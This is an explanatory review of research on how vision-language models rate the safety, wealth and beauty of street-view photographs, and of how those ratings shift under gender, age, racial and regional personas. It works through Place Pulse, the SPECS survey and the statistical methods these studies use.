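# Bias in vision-language models' judgements of streets, parks and neighbourhoods

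## What the models are asked to judge, and whose view counts

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers in urban studies now show these models street-view images, which are street-level photographs usually taken from a mapping service, and ask how safe, wealthy, lively or beautiful the place looks. Surveys of people are slow and expensive, and researchers hope a model can do the same job for a whole city, for planners among others. The models are asked to judge urban perception, or how a place strikes people, rather than measured facts such as the crime rate. A street has to look safe to somebody, so every rating implies an observer, even when the person who wrote the prompt had none in mind.

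One part of the model turns the photograph into numbers, which the language model processes along with the question to write an answer. The model needs no special training on safety ratings. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) asked four models to label places Safe or Unsafe and give three keywords to justify the label. For a dim industrial road, the answer might be "Unsafe: isolated, poor lighting, no pedestrians". This prompt is neutral because it describes no observer. A persona prompt opens with a sentence such as "You are an elderly woman" and keeps the same photograph and question.

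### From paired photographs to scores

Researchers set people this task before vision-language models existed. For *The Collaborative Image of The City*, Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013) built a website, the first version of Place Pulse, that showed visitors two random photographs from a set of 4,136 taken in New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg, without indicating which city each came from. Visitors clicked on the place that looked safer, more upper-class or more unique, or marked the two as equal. The site collected 208,738 votes from 7,872 people in 91 countries.

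A photograph may happen to face weak opponents, and the scoring rule corrects for that. Let W be the share of its comparisons that an image wins and L the share it loses. Then

Q = (10/3) × (W + average W of the images it beat − average L of the images that beat it + 1)

which runs from 0 to 10. An image that wins 60% of its comparisons, beats images with an average W of 0.5 and loses to images with an average L of 0.2 scores 10/3 × 1.9, or about 6.3.

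Place Pulse 2.0 extended the original project to 56 cities in 28 countries. For *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) gathered 110,988 Google Street View images and asked people six questions about pairs of them: which place looks safer, livelier, wealthier, more beautiful, more boring or more depressing. They collected 1,169,078 comparisons between May 2013 and February 2016 and used them to train a neural network to predict which of two streets people would pick. Later researchers have continued to use both the images and the six questions.

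Researchers often turn these votes into scores with TrueSkill, a method Microsoft Research devised to rank players in multiplayer games. Every image starts with the same estimated score and a wide margin of uncertainty. When an image wins a comparison, its score rises and the loser's falls, and both change much more if the result was unexpected. The uncertainty shrinks as votes come in. Dubey and colleagues say the scores need 24 to 36 comparisons per image to settle, but they had about 7.7 per image for safety and 2.4 for boredom. Beneduce and colleagues kept only the images with at least 22 safety votes, which left 1,530 of the 110,988.

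The voters were 81,630 online volunteers, recruited mostly through media coverage and Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in online games, architecture, cities, sociology or planning. The United States supplied 31.4% of them, India 22.4% and the United Kingdom 5.8%. The team did not record their age, gender or race, explaining that the first Place Pulse had found that such things made no difference. The voters in that earlier study were 76% male, with a median age of 28. Salesses and colleagues had compared the scores given by men and women, by younger and older voters, and by Americans and everyone else. Each pair of scores agreed about as well as the scores of two random groups of the same size.

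That result is weaker than it looks, because a paired comparison records only which of two streets a person prefers. Suppose a woman finds every street somewhat more threatening than her brother does, but ranks them in the same order. They will click on the same pictures, so the data won't show the difference between them.

### How much people differ

In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 paid participants, 200 each from Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States. They recorded each participant's gender, age, income, education, race and personality, which Place Pulse 2.0 had left out. The participants compared 400 images, 80 each from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco. They answered the six Place Pulse questions and four new ones about which place looked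 greener, better for walking, better for cycling, or more like somewhere they would want to live nearby. The dataset is called SPECS (Street Perception Evaluation Considering Socioeconomics).

Gender produced the most differences. With all five countries pooled, men's and women's safety scores differed at p = 0.008, where p is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups agreed. A low p-value does not mean the gap is large. Men and women also differed in the United States on where they would live, and in Nigeria on where they would cycle. The only age gap was in the Netherlands, where people in their twenties and people over 50 differed on cycling (p = 0.038). In the United States, the lowest income group differed from the two higher ones on safety (p = 0.021 and 0.004). No demographic characteristic made a significant difference in Chile or Singapore.

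Quintana and colleagues found only eight gaps. Five characteristics, ten questions and six pools of raters (each country, and everyone together) allow up to 300 tests, though some groups were too small to test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about fifteen gaps in 300 tests. *My street is better than your street* (Quintana, Gu and Biljecki, 2024), an earlier pilot with 207 participants in Singapore and the San Francisco area, found that younger and older people differed on which streets looked boring and depressing, but in the full survey no demographic group differed on either. Still, some of the group scores rested on as few as four votes per image, which is noisy enough to hide real disagreement. As in Place Pulse, the paired format also cannot detect whether one group is generally more fearful than another. Quintana and colleagues also cite earlier work in which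 women rated unsafe-looking scenes as less safe than men did.

Whether people are rating their own city seems to matter more than which country they live in. Overall scores varied little between raters from different countries, but people's ratings of their own city differed more from their ratings of the other four. Participants in Santiago rated the other cities 0.48 standard deviations above their own for beauty, which is about half the typical spread of the scores and the largest such gap in the survey. Nigerians rated Abuja 0.39 below the others for beauty, while participants from around San Francisco rated their city 0.31 above the others for safety. Some of these gaps may reflect differences between the cities rather than between the raters, since Amsterdam had the highest median on every positive question when everyone's votes were pooled.

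*It is not always greener on the other side* (Quintana, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same data, looked only at greenery. It found that how green a street looked to people depended on where they lived, but found no effect of gender, age, income, education or race. In one example, participants saw two nearly bare streets, one in Abuja and one in Amsterdam, with vegetation in 3% and 4% of the picture. Americans thought the Abuja street was greener, Dutch and Chilean participants thought the Amsterdam street was, and Singaporeans and Nigerians saw little difference. However, in the paper's model for predicting greenness scores, adding where the raters lived to the image features barely improved the predictions.

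### Whose traits the prompt names

A prompt can assign demographic traits to the observer, the residents or the asker, and studies of bias in place ratings differ in which of these they test. The observer is the person whose view the model is told to imagine, as in "You are a Black woman of 30. Does this street look safe?" The residents are the people who live there, as in "This street is in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood. Does it look safe?" The name of a well-known district can also suggest who lives there without mentioning them. The asker is the user, as in "I am a Muslim father of two and I'm moving to Chicago. Where should I look for a flat?"

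A changed answer means different things depending on whether the observer, the residents or the user was described differently. People see streets differently, so an observer's traits may be a good reason for a rating to change. The residents' ethnicity changes nothing in the photograph, and a model that rates the street lower because of it is repeating a stigma that human raters also attach to Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. A change that depends on the user is harder to interpret. The model may be meeting a need the user stated or steering them away from districts they would have liked, and a single answer rarely shows which.

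Even where it is reasonable in principle for a model's answers to change with the stated observer, they may change in the wrong way. Persona sensitivity is how much the answers change when the stated observer does, and measuring it requires only a model and a set of photographs. Demographic fidelity is how closely the answers under a persona match those of real people in that group, so measuring it also requires those people's judgements of the same photographs. Place Pulse 2.0 has no record of who its voters were, so Beneduce and colleagues describe their results as establishing "persona sensitivity, not demographic fidelity".

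In an invented example, men call 25 of 100 photographs unsafe and women call 30. A model whose count rises from 25 to 45 when the prompt specifies a woman has moved in the right direction, but by four times the right amount. A model whose count rises from 25 to 30 has the correct unsafe rate (the share of images it labels unsafe), but it may have labelled different photographs unsafe from the ones women did. A model whose count stays at 25 misses a real but small difference between men's and women's judgements.

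Beneduce and colleagues point out that "neutral" means only that the prompt names no observer. The model's answer can still reflect some people's views more than others', and reference scores from Place Pulse over-represent the views of people who saw its advertisements.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The first meaning of bias is departure from a measured fact. Greenery can be measured as the share of vegetation pixels in the image, but beauty has no such measure. For safety, the obvious candidate is crime. Salesses and colleagues found that perceived safety tracked homicides across New York zip codes even after they controlled for income, population, area and age. But a street can look dangerous and have little crime, and Place Pulse scores record only how safe a street looks.

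*Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, on about 1,200 photographs from households in 54 countries. None of the photographs showed a person, and each had a correct label, such as kitchen or bedroom, so accuracy could be measured. The classifiers' top five guesses included labels such as "slum", "jail cell" or "landfill" for 27% of the images, and more often the poorer the family. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, used such labels for only 3% of images from the least developed countries and for none from the most developed. It was still far less accurate on images from the least developed countries (43% against 91%), and it more often gave vague answers such as "room" for them (37% against 5%). Greene, Josyula and colleagues suggest that the vague answers could come from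 low confidence or from a deliberate policy of avoiding offence.

Bias can also mean that a model's judgements differ from those of the people concerned, usually the residents of a place or the group that a persona names. Quintana and colleagues used an image model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 to score the SPECS photographs, then compared its scores with their participants'. The model's median score was 15% higher for safety, 38% higher for beauty and 71% higher for liveliness. Part of the difference may come from how the scores are calculated, since the model's is a probability multiplied by ten and the participants' is based on a tally of wins. The researchers advise retraining such models on local ratings before using them locally.

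The last meaning of bias is unequal treatment, where a model rates the same photograph differently because the prompt associates it with a different group. This is the easiest bias to test for because the test requires neither crime figures nor a survey. Whether the difference is a fault depends on whose traits the prompt changed.

Matching people's ratings can conflict with treating identical photographs equally. If the people of a city look down on one district, a model that closely matches their ratings will also mark down a photograph when the prompt places it in that district. Correcting that unequal treatment would move the model's ratings further from theirs. A model that gives every observer the same answer treats identical photographs equally, but it will be wrong about any group that sees the street differently.

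## Safety ratings in 56 cities under eleven stated identities

Beneduce and colleagues tested one model in the first version of their safety study, posted in March 2025, and have since rewritten it to cover four. The four are LLaVA 1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which are open models that anyone can download, and two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each model rated the same photographs under a neutral prompt and eleven personas: two genders, three age groups and six racial or ethnic groups.

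The photographs are the 1,530 in Place Pulse 2.0 with at least 22 safety votes, which Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception*, recommended as the minimum for reliable scores from paired comparisons. Beneduce and colleagues ranked the photographs by TrueSkill score and split them at the median, which gave 751 safe streets and 779 unsafe ones. The website asked voters only which of two streets looked safer, so "unsafe" in this study means that a street ranked in the lower half. Gu and colleagues warn that paired comparisons have meaning only within the set of images and the pool of raters that produced them.

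The persona prompts open with a role, such as "Assume the role of a female person", and add an instruction to consider how someone of that gender would perceive the area. The researchers ran the main set of prompts twice on each model and averaged the two runs.

### The lean towards "safe"

The researchers' main score is F1 for the Safe class, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the streets a model called safe that really carry the safe label. Recall is the share of all the safe streets that the model found. Then

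F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated this for each city and averaged the 56 results, so Amsterdam, with 5 photographs, counts as much as New York, with 60. The table gives the results under the neutral prompt. All are percentages except the slope, which relates each city's predicted unsafe rate to its labelled one.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Unsafe rate | Slope across cities |
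|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 65.4 | 51.5 | 99.7 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 69.4 | 58.7 | 91.0 | 24.9 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.9 | 57.4 | 91.7 | 22.7 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 56.3 | 94.6 | 18.7 | 0.53 |

Those F1 scores are not much higher than a program would get by answering Safe to every photograph. Such a program would have perfect recall, and its precision in each city would equal the share of safe streets there. Based on the study's city counts, its average F1 would be about 63%, less than three points below LLaVA's and about six below the other models'.

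People disagree about which streets look safe, so perfect agreement with the labels was never possible. *UrbanAlign* (2026), which presents a method for bringing vision-language models' choices between pairs of streets closer to people's, reports that when the human votes in Place Pulse are split in half, the two halves agree on safety about 82% of the time. This gives a rough upper limit for agreement, but it concerns choices between two streets and does not carry over directly to Safe and Unsafe labels.

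Two comparisons with the labels give better evidence than F1 that the models respond to the pictures. Of the photographs that none of the four models called unsafe, 35% were labelled unsafe. The share rose to 75% when one model called the street unsafe, 79% with two, 93% with three and 98% with all four. Every model also gave more Unsafe answers for cities with more streets labelled unsafe, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71.

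When all four models made the same mistake, they had nearly always called a photograph safe when its label was unsafe. They agreed that about 1,055 photographs were safe, of which about 370 were labelled unsafe. They agreed that about 85 were unsafe, of which on average fewer than two were labelled safe. Most of the shared mistakes were on streets just below the median, where human voters were also least decisive.

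Beneduce and colleagues call this a "Safe-bias" and treat it as a failure of calibration, meaning that the models' ratings differ in size from the reference even when they rank the streets in roughly the right order. The models label far fewer streets unsafe than the 51% in the reference, but that figure results from the researchers' decision to split the photographs at the median. Had they labelled only the bottom quarter unsafe, Gemini's rate of 24.9% would have looked about right. The models do lean towards "safe" relative to these labels, but this doesn't show that they underestimate danger, or even that they rate streets as safer than the people who voted did.

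The slopes measure how strongly the models' ratings differ between cities. With a slope of 1, a city with ten percentage points more unsafe-labelled streets would get ten points more Unsafe answers. If 20% of streets carry the unsafe label in one city and 80% in another, the fitted lines give a gap in Unsafe answers of about 14 points for LLaVA and about 37 for Qwen, instead of 60. Both models therefore rate the worst and best cities as much more alike than human voters did.

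### Why the scores fall in the Global South

F1 averaged between 71% and 74% in the 45 cities that the researchers assign to the Global North, and between 42% and 52% in the 11 they assign to the Global South. The revised study attributes the gap to the models' tendency to rate streets as "safe", which lowers their scores wherever few streets carry the safe label. The first version had suggested, roughly, that the models have seen too few photographs of Brazilian or Mexican streets to judge them properly.

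LLaVA identified every photograph labelled safe in both Sydney and Belo Horizonte, but its F1 was 91% in Sydney and 21% in Belo Horizonte. It tended to call nearly everything safe, which is usually correct in Sydney, where 84% of the photographs carry the safe label, but usually wrong in Belo Horizonte, where only 2 of 27 do. The effect also occurs outside the South. All four models called all 11 photographs of Kyoto safe when only two carried that label, and each had an F1 of 31%.

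The program that always answers Safe would have a North–South gap of more than 30 points, wider than the gap for any of the four models (22 to 29 points). The models all misjudged the same photographs in about 24% of cases in the North and 24% in the South. Because far more southern streets are labelled unsafe, these shared mistakes equal roughly 54% of the North's unsafe streets and 32% of the South's. By this measure, the models missed a larger share of the unsafe streets in rich cities.

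The labels could still have a regional bias. Most Place Pulse voters lived in the Global North, so the low scores of São Paulo or Bangkok may partly reflect how those cities look to outsiders. A model that disagrees with these labels could be closer to what residents think.

### One comparison, step by step

To measure the effect of a persona, the researchers compared each city with itself. Four invented cities are enough to show the method:

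| City | Unsafe rate, male persona | Unsafe rate, female persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| B | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| C | 10% | 14% | +4 |
| D | 40% | 38% | −2 |

The mean difference is (10 + 6 + 4 − 2) / 4 = 4.5 points. Pairing matters because the unsafe rate varies far more between cities than between the two personas. City D, for example, has a higher rate than city C under both personas, and subtracting within each city removes that variation.

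A sign-flip permutation test checks whether chance could produce a mean of 4.5. If the persona had no effect, each city's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test keeps the sizes of the differences and tries other combinations of plus and minus signs. Four cities allow 16 combinations, and four of these give a mean at least as far from zero as 4.5: the observed one, the one with all positive signs, and the same two with every sign reversed. The p-value is 4/16, or 0.25, so four cities are too few to rule out chance. With 56 cities there are too many combinations to list, so Beneduce and colleagues drew 10,000 at random.

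The paper also reports Cohen's d_z, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the example the standard deviation is 5, so d_z = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. A large d_z means the shift was consistent from city to city, but a large shift isn't always consistent. LLaVA's unsafe rate rose by 16.1 points under the young persona with a d_z of 1.22, while Qwen's rose by 11.0 points under the elderly persona with a d_z of 1.70.

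Gemini's ratings of the real cities averaged 2.15 points lower with the Black persona than with the neutral one. The d_z was −0.37, which implies that the standard deviation of the differences was about 5.8 points. About 70 of the 10,000 random combinations gave a mean difference that far from zero, so p = 0.007.

The decrease under Gemini's Black persona is one of 44 comparisons with the neutral prompt (eleven personas in four models), and the researchers did not adjust their p-values for the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about two of the 44 would be significant even if personas had no effect. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The decrease would then have a p-value of about 0.3 and no longer be significant. The large effects all have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant.

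### Women and men

The table gives the change in each model's unsafe rate from neutral, in percentage points.

| Persona | LLaVA | Gemini | Qwen | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +3.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +5.8 |
| Female | +7.1 | +18.5 | +8.5 | +27.9 |
| Young | +16.1 | +18.3 | +3.9 | +10.8 |
| Middle-aged | +5.1 | +6.6 | +3.1 | +5.7 |
| Elderly | +3.5 | +18.1 | +11.0 | +22.7 |
| White | +1.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
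| Asian or Pacific Islander | +4.9 | +0.6 | +5.5 | +4.0 |
| Hispanic | +7.7 | −0.4 | +7.6 | +4.8 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | +10.0 | −1.3 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Black | +21.7 | −2.2 | +22.4 | +10.4 |
| Native American | +38.0 | +17.1 | +18.8 | +6.4 |

Gender was the only trait that shifted all four models' ratings in the same direction. Each model labelled more streets unsafe for a woman than for a man, by 3.7 points in LLaVA, 7.6 in Qwen, 16.6 in Gemini and 22.1 in GPT-5.1. The unsafe rate for the male persona stayed within six points of the neutral rate in every model, so the gap comes mostly from a higher rate for the female persona.

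The direction of the gap fits research, cited by Quintana and colleagues, that women are more wary of unsafe-looking streets. Nobody knows how large the gap should be for these photographs. GPT-5.1's 22 points could be far too large, or LLaVA's 3.7 could be too small. Beneduce and colleagues acknowledge that, without human ratings by group, the experiment measures how much a stated identity changes a model's ratings, not how well those ratings match the ratings of real people in that group.

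With the female persona, GPT-5.1 labels about 47% of streets unsafe, closer to the reference rate of 51% than with any other persona. This is no reason to think that the model labels streets more accurately with that persona, because the median split would have produced a reference rate of about half whoever had voted.

### Race and ethnicity

The Black persona raised the share of streets labelled unsafe by 22.4 points over the neutral prompt in Qwen, 21.7 in LLaVA and 10.4 in GPT-5.1, but lowered it slightly in Gemini. The Native American persona raised the share in all four models, including by 38 points in LLaVA. The White persona changed it by no more than about two and a half points in any model.

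The models differ, so results from testing one may not generalise to the others. Testing only Gemini with a Black persona would have found almost no effect, while the same test on Qwen would have found one of the largest effects in the study.

The experiment can't show why a model gives a higher unsafe rate for a Black observer. The prompt doesn't specify who lives on the street, so the model is not marking the street down for having Black residents. It might be drawing on real accounts of feeling unwelcome or threatened in public places, or it might associate the word "Black" with danger wherever the word appears. Quintana and colleagues found no significant difference between racial groups on safety. The only racial difference they found was between Asian and white participants in the United States, on which streets looked lively. This does not show that the models are wrong, because participants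 chose between pairs of streets, and those choices don't reveal whether one group is more fearful overall.

The labels add to the difficulty because they are broadly American categories, and the models applied them to photographs from Bucharest and Bangkok. The prompt also omits details that a human respondent might reasonably ask for, such as whether the Native American looking at a Bangkok flyover lives there, is visiting, or has only seen the picture.

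### Age

The effect of the observer's age differed between models. GPT-5.1 and Qwen labelled the most streets unsafe when the observer was elderly. Gemini's unsafe rate rose by about 18 points for both young and elderly observers. In LLaVA, the young persona had by far the largest effect, and the elderly persona was closest to neutral.

The first version of the study found the opposite age effect for LLaVA, which makes the result look even less dependable as evidence of how the model treats old people. In that version, LLaVA's unsafe rate rose by 32 points for an elderly observer and by only 5 for a young one. The original prompt had told the model not to assume safety without clear evidence and to lean towards Unsafe when it saw prominent risks. The researchers dropped those instructions in the revision, and LLaVA's neutral unsafe rate fell from about 34% to 5.5%. They also changed the set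 of photographs, so the wording may not account for all of the difference.

### Combined identities and larger models

Because real observers have a gender, an age and a race all at once, the researchers also tested all 36 combinations of the two genders, three ages and six racial or ethnic groups on the same photographs. They ran this test only once per model. They describe the results as a record of how the models behave and make no claim about how people in these groups see streets.

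When the prompt gave race and age as well as gender, three of the models, Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.1, still labelled more streets unsafe for the woman than for the man in every combination. But GPT-5.1's gender gap averaged about 7 points, down from 22 when gender was the only trait in the prompt. Qwen's gap between Black and White personas also narrowed, from about 22 points to 15. Qwen labelled the most streets unsafe for a young Black woman (43%) and the fewest for a young White man (21%).

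LLaVA's large effects disappeared when the identity included a gender and an age. None of the 36 combinations had an unsafe rate above 4%, which is below the model's neutral rate. "Native American" alone had produced a rate of 44%, but the rates for Native American men and women of every age were between 1% and 3%. The 44% rate looks more like a reaction to one particular wording than a settled association between Native Americans and danger, which adding a gender and an age should not have erased.

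A separate test compared three sizes of LLaVA 1.6, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). F1 rose slightly with size, from 65.4% to 68.1%. The unsafe rates followed no such trend:

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.5% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| Female | 12.6% | 70.2% | 12.3% |
| Male | 8.9% | 62.6% | 9.0% |
| Young | 21.6% | 63.2% | 13.6% |
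| Elderly | 8.9% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Native American | 43.9% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| Black | 27.6% | 94.2% | 12.0% |
| White | 7.2% | 15.2% | 9.5% |

Beneduce and colleagues report that the order of the personas is the same at every size. The rate is higher for women than for men and higher for young people than for elderly people, and the Native American and Black personas have the two highest rates among the racial groups. They conclude that size changes the strength of the biases but not their direction.

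That holds when one persona is compared with another, but not when a persona is compared with the neutral prompt. Specifying a woman raised the unsafe rate in the 7B and 13B models and lowered it in the 34B model. The gaps between personas also differed greatly in size across models. The unsafe rate for the Black persona was 79 points above the rate for the White persona in the 13B model, but 2.5 points above it in the 34B model. The 13B model's unsafe rate for a Native American observer was 99.1%, so its answers hardly depended on the photograph.

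### Whom the neutral answer resembles

The revised paper is more careful than the first version, which had a section headed "Neutral Prompt is a Middle Age Male". The male persona is still closer to neutral than the female one in all four models. The middle-aged persona is the closest of the three ages in Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.1, but the elderly persona is closest in LLaVA. White is the closest racial group on average, although the Middle Eastern or North African persona has the unsafe rate nearest to neutral in GPT-5.1, and the Hispanic persona does in Gemini.

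A persona's agreement with the neutral prompt depends partly on how much it changes the share of photographs labelled Unsafe, so this result does not prove that the models judge streets as a middle-aged white man would. The researchers measure agreement by counting how often a persona's label matches the neutral label for the same photograph. Suppose a persona changes a% of the photographs from Safe to Unsafe and b% from Unsafe to Safe. The unsafe rate then changes by a − b points, while the two prompts disagree on a + b per cent of the photographs. Agreement can therefore never exceed 100% minus the size of the change in the unsafe rate, so a persona that changes the rate a lot must agree less with neutral, whatever its point of view.

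In the first version's test of LLaVA, the elderly persona raised the unsafe rate by 32.2 points and agreed with neutral on 67.8% of the photographs. These figures add up to 100, so practically every changed label went from Safe to Unsafe, and the agreement figure adds no information beyond the unsafe rate. The male persona raised the rate by 3.3 points and agreed with neutral on 90.0% of the photographs. Agreement adds a little information here, because it shows that about 7% of the labels changed from Safe to Unsafe and 3% from Unsafe to Safe.

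Of the 44 changes from neutral in the four-model test, 40 are increases, including all four for the male persona. Part of the rise may come from asking the model to consider any particular person's safety. If so, the male persona is close to neutral because "male" adds little to that general effect, which is a more modest finding than that the models judge from a male point of view. Comparing two personas avoids this problem, which is one reason to trust the gap between women and men more than any persona's distance from neutral.

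### City rankings

The personas changed the number of unsafe streets much more than they changed the order of the cities. In the first version, which covered LLaVA only, the researchers ranked the cities by unsafe rate under each of their prompts and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a city's two ranks and n is the number of cities. Identical rankings give 1. The reported value is 0.976, which for 56 cities corresponds to a typical move of three or four places. The prompts in that comparison included 32 nationalities, and the order of the cities stayed almost the same even though the average unsafe rate ranged from 20% for Singaporean to 40% for Botswanan.

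A persona that makes the model stricter everywhere, without changing what it looks for, would produce this pattern. Any of those prompts would give nearly the same list of the cities that look least safe to the model, but the number of streets rated unsafe would depend on the prompt. The ranking of streets within a city could also change between prompts, because averaging over many photographs hides changes in individual ones.

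### What the keywords can and cannot explain

The keywords suggest that the models associate safe streets with similar, fairly conventional features. In GPT-5.1's answers, words such as "residential", "well-maintained", "daylight", "greenery" and "parked cars" tend to appear together for safe streets. Its words for unsafe streets form three looser groups: neglect and emptiness ("graffiti", "deserted", "poor lighting"), places that are hard to walk in ("no sidewalks", "high speed traffic"), and industrial areas. The groups of unsafe words were only moderately similar across repeated runs with LLaVA, so the researchers treat them as rough themes.

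To explain the gender gap, the study compared keywords from a model's answers about photographs it had labelled differently for the male and female personas. The female persona's answers more often mentioned isolation, poor lighting, limited visibility and a lack of pedestrians, while the male persona's more often mentioned houses, good maintenance, daylight and order. This fits common ideas about what makes women feel unsafe in public, but the keywords may not show which parts of the picture the model weighed differently.

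The method would produce much of this contrast anyway. The researchers selected only photographs that one persona had rated Safe and the other Unsafe. Words that justify Safe will differ from words that justify Unsafe, whatever led the model to its choice. The answer format also puts the classification before the keywords, so the model has already written its classification when it lists its reasons.

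Some of the reasons contradict each other. Gemini rated one photograph of San Francisco Safe when answering as a man, with the keyword "clear visibility", and Unsafe when answering as a woman, with "limited visibility". For a street in Tokyo, its neutral answer included "well-lit", and its answer as a young person included "dark". The visibility in a photograph does not depend on the viewer's gender, even though people notice different things in the same scene. At least one keyword in each pair was included because it fits the verdict. Beneduce and colleagues caution that the keywords are the model's written justifications and do not measure its attention or internal reasoning.

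LLaVA's answers sometimes did not refer to the picture. When prompted to judge a street in Toronto as a Native American, it answered "Unsafe", and its three keywords were "Native American", "Alaska Native" and "Unsafe".

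## Street scenes from around the world under seven regional viewpoints

Beneduce and colleagues varied the observer's gender, age and race, and their models could answer only Safe or Unsafe. In *Large language models perceive cities through a culturally uneven baseline*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead varied the part of the world the observer comes from. Three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) described each street in a short paragraph and, in a separate task, scored it from 0 to 100 on the six Place Pulse qualities.

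The 3,000 street-view photographs come from 20 regions of the world, with quotas by country, image provider and type of scene so that no one kind of street dominates. Each model saw every photograph under eight prompts. The neutral prompt was an instruction to imagine looking at the scene and give a brief impression. The other seven added "as a person with a cultural background from" and a region's name. The regions, adapted from United Nations statistics, were Oceania; Sub-Saharan Africa; Europe and Northern America; Latin America and the Caribbean; Eastern and South-eastern Asia; Central and Southern Asia; and Northern Africa and Western Asia. Every prompt included instructions to rely on visible evidence and not to identify the location. The three models produced 72,000 descriptions and 72,000 sets of scores in total.

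### How far a description moves

To compare the descriptions, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings a and b is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Let the first number be high for texts about greenery and the second for texts about traffic. The neutral description of a street is (4, 3), the description under one regional prompt is (3, 4), and under another it is (0, 5). All three have length 5. The first regional text lies 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 from the neutral one, and the second lies 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 from it.

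Averaged over the photographs and models, descriptions under the Europe and Northern America prompt were at a distance of 0.134 from the neutral ones, compared with an average of 0.174 for the other six prompts. In the first version, where the figures differ slightly, Europe and Northern America was the closest region in each of the three models, and Latin America and the Caribbean (0.189) and Oceania (0.192) were the furthest.

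The gap of 0.04 is consistent but small. On British photographs, a model's and a person's descriptions of the same scene are about 0.52 apart, so changing the region changes the text much less than replacing the model with a human writer would. The study did not test rewordings of the neutral prompt, which would have shown how much a description changes when the prompt's wording changes but its meaning stays the same.

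The first version also repeated the test on 100 other photographs with different sets of regions. With five broad regions, the combined region of Europe and Northern America was again the closest to neutral in all three models. With twenty narrower regions, this pattern mostly disappeared. The three regions closest to neutral on average were Central America, Northern America and Western Asia, but even Central America had a mean rank of 4.3 out of 20, so the order differed between models.

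Three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Gemma 3 27B) ordered the seven regions differently from GPT-5.2, with rank correlations of 0.18, 0.04 and 0.46 respectively. With only seven regions, a correlation must reach about 0.79 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The uneven baseline is therefore well supported for the three commercial models under the seven-region prompts, but much less so beyond them.

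### Wealth and safety scores

The scores allow a check that doesn't depend on the choice of words. For each region and quality, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the neutral score from the regional score for the same photograph, averaged the differences, and divided the average by the standard deviation of the neutral scores. If neutral wealth scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a shift of 0.5 means the regional prompt raised wealth scores by 7.5 points on average.

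The Sub-Saharan Africa prompt moved the scores most in all three models, by an average of 0.35 to 0.51 standard deviations, ignoring the direction of the change. Europe and Northern America moved them least, by 0.19 to 0.29. Wealth scores changed most, followed by safety, while beauty scores changed relatively little.

In the largest shifts, the models rated the same streets as wealthier and safer under non-Western prompts, especially the Sub-Saharan African one, by as much as 0.58 standard deviations. In the safety study, however, three of the four models called more streets unsafe when given a Black persona. The two studies used different models, and "Black" and "from Sub-Saharan Africa" are different descriptions, but the contrast makes it hard to argue that the models represent an African or Black observer's view of a street in one fixed way.

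A person used to poorer streets might well find an average street in the sample wealthy. But the models may also exaggerate that difference, or apply it to people it does not fit, such as a well-off resident of Nairobi. The human survey used in the study's later tests cannot show whether the models do this, because its participants only compared pairs of streets.

The neutral scores correlate somewhat with earlier measures of urban perception. Zhao and colleagues compared them with scores from an image model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 and found rank correlations of about 0.6 for beauty and 0.5 for wealth, but only about 0.3 for boredom. These correlations show agreement with another model, not directly with people's ratings.

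### Preference for one's own region

People often think well of the place they come from, and the researchers tested whether a regional prompt has the same effect on a model's descriptions. A classifier first gave each description a sentiment score, which is the probability that the text is positive minus the probability that it is negative. The scale runs from −1 to 1. The ingroup preference index for a region is then

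IPI = (own − other) / SD

"Own" is the average sentiment of descriptions of a region's streets under that region's prompt, "other" is the average for the same streets under the other regional prompts, and SD is the standard deviation of sentiment within the region. For example, if average sentiment for streets in Southern Asia is 0.94 under the matching prompt and 0.90 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the index is (0.94 − 0.90) / 0.40 = 0.10.

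| Region | Mean index | Models above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 0.160 | 3 of 3 |
| Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 0.125 | 3 of 3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.109 | 3 of 3 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 0.107 | 3 of 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.105 | 3 of 3 |
| Europe and Northern America | 0.053 | 2 of 3 |
| Oceania | −0.019 | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small. If the classifier's confidence is close to 100% for every text, an average of 0.90 means about 95 in 100 descriptions are positive, and an average of 0.94 means about 97 are.

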